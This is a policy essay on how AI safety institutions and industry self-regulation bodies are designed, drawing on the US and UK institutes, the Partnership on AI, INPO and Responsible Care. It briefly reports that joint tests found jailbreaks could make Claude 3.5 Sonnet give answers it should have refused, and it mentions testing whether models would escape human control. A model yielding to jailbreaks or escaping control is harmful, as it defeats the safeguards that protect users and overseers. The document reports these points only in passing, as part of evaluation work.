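The power to fine is too new for anyone to judge how the Office will use it. If the Office is strict with an American company, it does relatively little damage to the goal of building up a European industry, although European businesses that use the company's models may complain. Its two goals would conflict directly if it had to be strict with a European developer that the EU has supported with money or computing time, so the first serious case of that kind will be a much better test of whether one office can pursue both.

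## The argument for a broad mandate

People who prefer broad bodies can accept that staff with two goals drift towards the one whose results outsiders can count, and still argue that narrowness has disadvantages too. A broad body can share expensive equipment, weigh safety against other things people want, and address harms that no one would otherwise be responsible for. It may also be harder for one industry to dominate or for a government to shut down. But "broad" is as ambiguous as "narrow". Some of these arguments support a body with several goals, while others support only a body with more functions or a wider scope.

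### Sharing testers and computers

Much of the work of testing a frontier model is the same whatever the risk. Testers have to negotiate access with the developer, run the model securely, pay for computing time and build software that lets the model use tools. Suppose this groundwork costs £6 million a year, and a biology team and a cyberattack team cost another £4 million each. Two separate institutes would spend £20 million between them, while a joint one would spend £14 million, a saving that economists call an economy of scope.

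Real evaluations combine risks in this way. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, they examined its biological, cyber and software capabilities, and found that jailbreaks could get it to give answers it should have refused. A set-up for testing how well a model attacks a computer network can also help show whether the model would escape human control, since both tests let it act on its own over many steps. People who can run such tests are scarce, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that separate bodies each have to hire their own machine-learning experts.

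These are all safety risks, though, so the savings justify giving an institution many functions and a wide scope, but not a second goal. To justify adding industry growth as a goal, a defender of breadth would have to show that promoting AI takes the same people and machines. Some of that work does. According to NIST, its parent agency, the US centre has signed a memorandum to support AI evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Testers who know a model's weaknesses can presumably help a buyer choose one, but trade missions and tax incentives need different staff.

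Separate bodies can also share tools and services without merging. The UK institute has released testing tools, such as Inspect Evals, and one agency can pay another to run a test. Not every related task belongs in the same institution. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes a plan from October 2026 to give the UK institute another £120 million and spend £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which is different work from testing whether a model could help create one.

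### Weighing safety against its costs

A body that loses nothing by being cautious has little reason to stop asking for more caution. Suppose a model would cause £800 million of expected harm if its developer released it today, and each month of testing halves the remaining harm but delays £75 million in public benefits that are then lost, such as those from better medical software. The first three months of testing prevent £400 million, £200 million and £100 million of harm. The fourth prevents only £50 million, which is less than the benefits lost, so the public does best if testing stops after three months. A body that counts only harm would want a fourth month, and then a fifth, because each prevents some harm.

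Cihon and colleagues describe a case in which a narrow regime caused harm outside its remit. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The regime encouraged replacing them with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The protocol's members did not address this until they agreed the Kigali amendment nearly thirty years later. A body with a narrow goal can therefore come to take account of harm it had ignored, but this may take a long time.

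Making one body responsible for both sides wouldn't necessarily produce a better balance. The £75 million a month in the example is much easier to estimate than the £800 million, which nobody can calculate with confidence for a real frontier model. A body responsible for both will probably stop testing too early, for the reasons described in the multitask model.

Alternatively, someone above the safety body could weigh AI's benefits against its risks. The House of Commons business committee proposed this in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to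 £400 billion larger after ten years, but it wants people who answer to Parliament to weigh such benefits against the risks.

Ministers can set a general limit but can't rule on every release. The regulator would still have to make many small decisions about whether another week of tests is worthwhile, and it would need instructions on how to weigh the downsides of delay. A research institute needs such instructions much less, because developers can ignore its requests for more testing. The argument from trade-offs is therefore a good reason to give a single-purpose regulator a duty of proportionality, but it does little to justify giving a research body a second goal.

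### Harms that fall between bodies

Critics of the early AI safety institutes complained that their narrow focus left nobody responsible for other harms. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports this complaint. Digital Watch gives examples of these harms, including economic disruption and inequality in general and, in the British case, biased algorithms, data privacy and the social effects of AI already in use. The complaint was still current in late 2026, when Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the Trump administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter, which overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

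A government that funds an "AI safety institute" could easily think it has dealt with more of AI's problems than it has, because the word "safety" may hide what is left out. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use: making AI systems pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making deployed products reliable, and designing institutions to govern frontier development. A hiring program that works as designed and turns down qualified women doesn't fit easily under any of them.

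Oliver Ilott, then director of Britain's AI safety institute, gave the institutes' answer to this argument in 2024. He argued that the risks of AI depend so much on the setting that a single institution for all of them would be "like duplicating government itself". He said each part of government should deal with AI in its own field, and his institute would concentrate on the most advanced models.

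A narrow mandate works only if other parts of government can do the rest of the work. An equality regulator knows discrimination law but probably has few people who can test a large model, and no access to unreleased ones. The narrow institute would have to lend it staff and access, and someone would have to make sure it did.

But adding a harm to a mandate doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it either. Japan's institute has a wider scope than Britain's, including social impact, data governance and content. Its director, Akiko Murakami, has acknowledged that ordinary performance indicators are hard to set when AI changes so fast. If job losses or bias turn out to be harder to measure than hacking ability, staff in a broad institute may neglect them. Outsiders would be less likely to notice that gap inside one organisation than a gap between two.

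### Capture by a single industry

Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) that legislators shape an agency's later behaviour when they decide whether it will regulate one industry or several. A single-industry agency hears mostly from that industry, recruits from it, and may lose its reason to exist if the industry shrinks. When an agency regulates several industries, it hears from groups that want different things, and each has a reason to object when another gets a favour.

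The US Office of Thrift Supervision fits this account. It supervised only savings and loan institutions and was funded by their fees. A Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue in the years before the company collapsed in 2008. It also found that the agency's examiners had repeatedly identified serious problems at Washington Mutual without forcing it to fix them. Congress abolished the agency in 2010. The case doesn't isolate the effect of supervising a single industry, however, because the agency's reliance on fees may have done as much damage.

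The AI institutes similarly depend on AI companies. Iyer notes that the institutes need good relations with the companies to get access to their models, and IAPS reports criticism that this closeness, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. A broader body would also need access to these companies' models.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build frontier models and also run large parts of the markets for cloud computing, online advertising, retail or social media. A regulator for all digital technology might therefore deal with them on several subjects at once, and they could offer to accept a privacy rule in return for a milder safety rule. Macey's mechanism depends on industries having different interests. For AI, these industries might be banks, hospitals and insurers, which would suffer when a model fails.

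The research on capture doesn't support adding goals. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow says regulating a wider range of industries gives an agency some protection against capture, but she warns against giving it conflicting responsibilities. Before 2010, US banking regulators had to protect both banks' financial health and their customers, and the customers tended to lose out. Macey's and Barkow's arguments together suggest a body that pursues one goal across several industries. For AI safety, that could mean a regulator that oversees model developers, cloud providers and the companies that make DNA to order.

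Even that conclusion isn't certain. Cihon and colleagues point out that concentrating power in a single institution can make capture easier, since lobbyists then need to influence only one body. Having many institutions doesn't solve this, because powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting and small organisations can't.

### Political exposure and the two renamed institutes

A small body with one purpose has few supporters, so a government that loses interest in that purpose can easily close or redirect it. Digital Watch warned of this danger to the US AI Safety Institute after the November 2024 election, noting that the institute depended on a presidential order and that the new president had a record of deregulation. Within eight months of the election, both the British and American institutes had new names, although they had changed in very different ways.

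In Britain, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Kyle said its work wouldn't change, which was largely plausible because weapons and cyberattacks had been central to it from the start. The institute kept its single goal, but its scope expanded on crime and narrowed on bias and freedom of speech.

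The American change altered the institute's goal. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre kept much of the institute's work. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among its tasks. The centre would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and help American companies avoid foreign regulation that the administration considered excessive.

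By March 2026 the centre had changed from a single-purpose body to a multi-purpose one, and promoting AI was an explicit part of its job. Two of the five focus areas listed in a presentation by NIST (2026) were to support the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and to shape the international environment in favour of American AI. The other three were to track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries.

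The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) went on to do useful safety work. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. In April 2026 the centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. But it had a lot to do on $10 million a year, which would come to less than $600,000 per task if split evenly among the seventeen it was planning. It was preparing to carry out those tasks in December 2025 under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

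The centre was in a poor state by late 2026. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Associated Press found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI.

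The British institute had about eight times the American budget even before AFP reported the extra £120 million. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the institute's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute said it had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

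The institute's weak point is access to models. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, and the institute could only resume its tests in the autumn, starting with models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). No British law gives the institute a right to test frontier models. When the government announced further AI measures in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

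The American history supports the first half of the argument from exposure, because one announcement redirected a narrow body, but not the second half, because extra goals didn't protect the centre from losing its leaders or going silent. Its weakness is likelier to come from its legal position, since Congress had never fixed its mission in law and the Commerce Secretary could therefore change it. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to fix the mission in law and thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. With only two institutes, under very different governments, nobody can tell how much the mandate itself mattered.

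The US centre's broad mandate seems to have brought it some allies. Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A centre that helps companies test and sell their products has more to offer them than a purely cautionary body does. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would still support the centre if one of its reports stopped OpenAI from launching a product.

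### One central body or many

Cihon and colleagues ask a related question about international institutions: should one global body govern AI, or should many bodies each take a part? They drew on the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties, and wrote in 2020, before any of the national safety institutes existed. Their considerations point in different directions:

| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical example |
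|---|---|---|
| Political power | Towards one body | The World Trade Organization is so strong that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures |
| Cost and participation | Towards one body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements make it hard to take part |
| Speed | Towards several bodies | A 1947 round of tariff talks among 19 countries took 8 months; a later one among 125 parties took 91 |
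| Brittleness | Towards several bodies, but good design can help | The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s |
| Breadth or depth of agreement | Towards several bodies | The Paris climate agreement has few legal obligations, partly so that the US could join |
| Forum shopping | Either way | Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and won a treaty elsewhere |
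| Policy coordination | Either way | Separate trade treaties gradually merged into the World Trade Organization |

Forum shopping, or choosing the institution most likely to give you what you want, helped the landmine campaigners, but a powerful state can also use it to move an issue to a forum with no power to enforce its decisions. Strong institutions can also be brittle, meaning that they tend to fail badly when their circumstances change. Cihon and colleagues fear a "brittle dinosaur" that does little and blocks better efforts. They conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they want somebody to monitor whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps.

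Centralisation and breadth of mandate are separate issues. A central body could deal only with the most dangerous uses of AI, while a hundred scattered bodies could each have several conflicting goals. But the two debates overlap on what happens when an institution fails. A fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. For example, the British institute carried on when the American centre stopped publishing.

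The example is limited because the British institute had itself lost access to models through an American decision. Several institutions are a much better safeguard when they don't all depend on the same few companies and one government. The national institutes also coordinate through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes the network's agreed practices for automated tests. Cihon and colleagues hoped this sort of decentralised coordination might appear, although it covers how to measure and not what to do about the results.

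### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is the longest-running body with a broad mandate in this field. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016, and Apple and OpenAI joined the following year. Its board had equal numbers of company and non-company members. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations. Safety was one of its founding themes, alongside fairness, jobs, cooperation between people and machines, and the effects of AI on society.

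Its output has been equally varied. In 2019 its researchers released SafeLife, a simulated environment for testing whether an AI agent causes damage as a side effect of its task. The Partnership helped launch a public database of AI incidents in 2020. In 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large models safely and a framework for labelling and using AI-generated media. The framework's first supporters included OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. These results are respectable, but nearly all are voluntary guidance or research tools.

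The Partnership could be blunt, as in its April 2019 report on software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American courts use these estimates when deciding whom to detain before trial, and the report concluded that the tools weren't fit for this. The Partnership's largest members made little or no money from such tools.

Facial recognition was a harder subject, because Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had all sold it. In February 2020 the Partnership published a paper that explained the technology but didn't call for a ban. In June the three companies stopped or restricted their sales to police, but they acted separately and amid nationwide protests about police violence.

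Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it hadn't found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also referred to its campaign to ban facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance.

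A defender of the Partnership can fairly say that one resignation among more than 100 members proves little. The later framework on AI-generated media also shows that companies and human rights groups could agree on something specific. But Access Now's main complaint was about influence, and publishing more guidance doesn't address it. The Partnership's broad membership included critics but gave them no way to make a company act.

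This weakness doesn't come only from breadth, since the Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower goal and can't compel its members either. The Partnership's breadth brought in people willing to raise subjects that companies would rather avoid, and the Forum has no such people on its board. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Partnership when they helped found the Forum in 2023, so they evidently wanted something the Partnership didn't provide, perhaps a focus on severe risks or perhaps fewer critics.

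### Separate units in one organisation

If the savings come from sharing testers and the danger comes from mixing goals, one organisation with separate units could be a compromise. The EU AI Office has this form, and Digital Watch suspects that its more rigid hierarchy could slow the safety unit's response to new risks. A more basic question is how independent a unit can be when its parent organisation has different goals, which depends on who controls the unit's budget, who appoints and dismisses its head, and whom it reports to.

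An institution needs the freedom to spend its budget. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did early research on AI risk, had its own donors and a well-known director, but it belonged to the university's philosophy faculty. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020, and the university closed it in 2024. Wallsten draws on this history in proposing a research institution of about 14 scholars with an irrevocable endowment, so that neither a parent institution nor a donor could change its direction by withholding money. Such an endowment would be hard to arrange for a unit inside a government department, but Parliament could fix the unit's budget for several years and let it hire without the department's approval.

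The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows why control of the leadership also matters. In 2010 Congress placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, with its own director and with funding from the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of through an annual vote. The Federal Reserve may not interfere in the bureau's decisions or choose its staff. This protected the bureau from its host but not from the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 an acting director appointed by President Trump told staff to stop most of their work and declined the bureau's next funding instalment.

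Reporting lines caused trouble at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, and its investigations often led to criticism of other parts of the department. The board made its own findings but relied on the department for money and administration. In 1974 Congress decided that investigators needed complete separation and took the board out of the department.

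The British and American AI institutes are units of larger organisations with other goals. The American centre is part of NIST, which sits within a department that promotes US business. Neither its leadership nor its reporting line is secure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, but an informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to find out who changed a report.

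The British institute is part of the government's technology department and has had a more sympathetic audience. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham himself asked it to publish its letter of warning. A prime minister who found the letter inconvenient might not have asked. A separate safety unit therefore needs the right to publish its findings without its superiors' permission, except for details that would help an attacker.

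## Where developers' interests in joint safety work agree and where they part

A government can give an institute a goal and pay staff to pursue it. A body made up of competing companies also has to get them to join, pay their share and keep their promises, and giving it a narrow mandate doesn't solve those problems. AI developers have good reasons to want their rivals to be careful, but their reasons to take on the burden of care themselves are weaker and differ a lot between companies.

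### How one company's accident hurts the others

In December 1984, poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Shares in chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak also lost value, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which the American public, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish individual companies from the industry as a whole. The proportion of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

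Lenox treats a reputation shared in this way as a commons, like a fishing ground. Every company benefits from the reputation, including those that do nothing to protect it. The problem depends on outsiders not knowing which plants are dangerous. If they knew, they would punish the owners of those plants, and a careful company would have little to fear from a careless one.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that competition pushes developers to improve everyday reliability but not to prevent rare catastrophes. The public can compare chatbots fairly well on reliability, so developers have a commercial reason to stop their models from inventing facts, and whoever solves that problem will take customers from the rest. But buyers can't see how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, so a company that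 spends heavily on prevention can't easily win customers with it.

His evidence that developers neglect such risks is only suggestive. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority, but experts may want more work on their own subject regardless of how much companies spend on it.

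If Trout is right, a company has a reason to keep its safety methods secret where it can profit from safety by itself. Where it can't, it has a reason to want a joint effort but also a reason to let others pay for it.

### Six firms and one accident

Firms can be strongly tempted to let others pay for safety. In a simple example, six firms make the same risky product, and an accident at any one of them costs every firm 100 through lost customers, lawsuits and stricter rules. Each firm has a 4% chance of causing an accident in a given year and can cut that chance to 1% by spending 8 a year on safety.

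A firm acting alone would pay 8 to reduce its own expected losses by 3 (3% of 100), so it declines. Its effort would also save each of the other five firms 3. The total benefit would be 18, more than twice the cost, but 15 of it would go to rivals.

If all six firms act, each still pays 8, but now it gains 18, because the risk falls at all six places where an accident could hurt it. Each firm ends up 10 better off than if nobody had acted. The trouble is that it would do better still by letting the other five do the work:

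| This firm | The other five | Expected accident losses | Cost of effort | Total cost to this firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | No effort | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Effort | No effort | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Effort | Effort | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| No effort | Effort | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The firms face a free-rider problem because each saves 5 by making no effort, whatever the others do. All six can work this out, so none makes an effort, and each ends up with a cost of 24 when it could have had 14. No firm has made a mistake, and explaining the risk to them again wouldn't help.

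If firms that make no effort face a penalty above 5, skipping the work costs them more than it saves. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalty has to exceed 10. A firm that cares only about its own profit should vote for such a penalty, provided that it also applies to the other firms.

That changes if the firms have unequal amounts to lose. Suppose one of the six has large businesses elsewhere and loses only 10 from each accident. Even if all six act, it gains 1.8 and pays 8, so it stays out of any voluntary scheme. A penalty would have to exceed 7.7 to change its behaviour, and it has no reason to agree to one. But a firm that would lose 300 from each accident saves 9 through its own effort and will act even if no other firm does. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups sometimes provide a shared good because one or a few members value it enough to act alone.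 King and Lenox expected large chemical companies such as Du Pont to play this role.

The other five firms can manage without the reluctant one, since each would gain 15 at a cost of 8. Even three firms would gain 9 each, just enough to make the effort worthwhile. A group of three is also stable. If one member left, the other two would gain only 6 each for a cost of 8, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose out as well. A member of a group of four, however, can leave and expect the other three to continue. A purely voluntary scheme in this industry might therefore end up with three firms doing the work and three benefiting without contributing. Lenox reports something similar in the chemical industry, where a critical number of companies kept a joint programme going although each would have gained by free-riding.

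Some of the example's omissions make cooperation look harder than it is. The firm that causes an accident usually suffers more than its rivals. If its own accidents cost it 300 and other firms' accidents cost it 100, the effort would pay for itself. Other omissions make cooperation look easier than it is. A firm can gain customers from a rival's accident, which reduces its interest in preventing one. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with few assets may behave like the firm with only 10 to lose, however great the damage.

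The arithmetic also adds up the losses when several accidents happen in the same year. If a second accident did no further harm, each firm would gain about 16 from joint effort instead of 18, so the conclusion would be the same. A bigger problem for AI is that nobody knows the real percentages. The table also counts only the firms' own losses. The public's losses from an accident might be many times larger, so even six firms that cooperated perfectly could spend far too little from the public's point of view.

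### Disagreement among well-meaning companies

Joint safety work can fail even when developers aren't selfish. Trout also applies to AI what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everybody. Suppose six developers each have the same dangerous model, all want only what is best for the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. If they decide separately and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 26%.

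A penalty for carelessness wouldn't help much, because the developer that releases the model believes it has been careful. Sharing test results would help more, since the doubts of five rivals are evidence that the sixth developer has missed something, but only if that developer listens. Trout thinks AI founders are unusually prone to overconfidence, partly because venture capital rewards people who take large risks and grow fast.

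### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979, the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against the whole nuclear industry, which showed American utilities how much they depended on one another. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO is a private non-profit, funded by the utilities, that promotes the safe operation of nuclear plants.

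INPO's inspectors visit plants, write report cards and recommend changes. Its staff also do research and share good practice between plants. Much of its influence comes from peer pressure. Rees describes closed meetings where the chief executives see how each company's plants were rated, so the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues whose businesses his plant could ruin.

Utilities also face financial pressure. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Because policyholders own the mutual, careful utilities pay for a careless one's losses and can insist on better behaviour. Trout thinks this explains why the mutual did more for safety than the ordinary insurer that already covered utilities against third-party claims before Three Mile Island. He admits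 that nobody can tell how many accidents there would have been without the older insurer.

The threat of government action reinforces this peer pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission then inspected the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Trout, relying on Rees, describes a case in which INPO got a utility's top executives removed by giving the commission damaging information. A chief executive who ignored his peers therefore risked his licence as well as his standing among them. Trout also cites the argument that the scheme has lasted because the industry still fears stricter regulation.

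Sharing losses was not enough by itself to make American nuclear operators organise. Since 1975, American law has required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, with the money due only after the accident. In the terms of the six-firm example, Congress ensured that one firm's accident would cost all of them. Trout observes that the operators still created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective inspection body until an accident frightened them and they had to pay premiums in advance. This is evidence against the hope that AI developers will organise themselves merely because they can foresee a shared disaster.

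Trout calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. That may well be right, but the government tightened its own rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The industry was also easy to organise. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor, and it could usually pass on the cost of safety in its electricity bills. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, investors and engineers.

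INPO also had a narrow mandate. The utilities left lobbying and promotion to other associations, while chemical companies put their safety programme inside a trade association.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 in response to the Bhopal disaster and the industry's poor reputation. The association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful government regulation. It required every member to adopt the programme, whose declared aims were to improve companies' environmental and safety performance and thereby improve the public's opinion of them.

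Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't say how large they should be, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

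King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, could work without formal sanctions. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

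Comparing raw emissions would have been unfair to big plants and to those that make inherently dirty products, so King and Lenox proceeded in steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release. A plant's score was the gap between this figure and its actual releases.
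3. They combined the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to plants with more production.
4. They compared the yearly changes at member and non-member companies, allowing for size, public visibility and how far each company specialised in chemicals. In a further test they also allowed for any fixed differences between companies that their data didn't capture.

Members tended to be large, well known and specialised in chemicals, as expected of companies with a lot to lose from a bad reputation. But companies were also more likely to belong if they polluted more than others of their size and branch, or if they were in a dirtier branch. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. Lenox later summarised the results as weak evidence that members reduced emissions more slowly than comparable non-members.

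The most likely explanation is that a company with a poor record could point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Since nobody checked, it could get this benefit without doing the work.

The study has limits that matter when applying it to AI. It measured routine emissions because serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single company. It also couldn't easily detect benefits that spread beyond the members. The codes required members to help their suppliers and customers improve, and if that worked, non-members would have become cleaner too, narrowing the gap between the groups. The industry as a whole did become cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

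Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarises their work, at least one programme attracted the more polluting companies and another attracted the cleaner ones. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion made the difference, and four programmes are too few to support a firmer conclusion. Their explanation does fit the six-firm example, because a company that wants the reputation of membership without doing the work will avoid a programme that might publicly expel it.

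By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the changes seemed to have helped. In newer research, participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals.

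He also reports that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried about chemical production. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that problems at one member company caused the rest of the industry. Both findings show that companies can repair a shared reputation by acting together. But members profit from a calmer public whether or not their plants have become safer, so an AI industry body could benefit its members in the same way without making their models safer.

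### What divides the AI developers

The leading AI companies now say publicly that they want outside scrutiny. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the proposals that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in mid-2026. All three want independent tests of frontier models before release, a body that can limit access to models it considers too dangerous, and American leadership of the system. They also want the rules to apply only to the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe.

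Developers disagree about who should have final authority, and in the six-firm example this determines whether a reluctant company can stay out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it starts work, which would bind every American developer, however much it stood to lose. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body under government supervision, and might later make them a condition of selling in the market. Under his plan, a company with little interest in joint safety work could decline at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum, led by the United States, that certifies both countries and companies. Those that did not comply would lose access to frontier models and markets.

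| Company | Main business | Position on record in 2026 | Among the signatories of the Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | A federal agency that can block releases | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | An international certification forum under US leadership | Yes |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, mostly closed models | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | No |
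| Meta | Advertising on social media, open and closed models | Opposes new AI regulation | No |
| Nvidia | Chips | Opposes new AI regulation and disputes the warnings | No |
| Cohere | Models for businesses | Accepts guardrails but objects to the leaders writing them | Yes |

Developers behind the leaders have reason to suspect rules that the leaders design. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complicated certification. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 10% at one with sales of $200 million. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times reports that he objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, and that he accuses the American leaders of forming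 a "cartel".

An exemption for less capable models would relieve followers of most of the burden, but they could still complain that they have little influence over the standards. The organisers of the planned standards authority expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Standards written by others could still bind these companies later if their models become capable enough.

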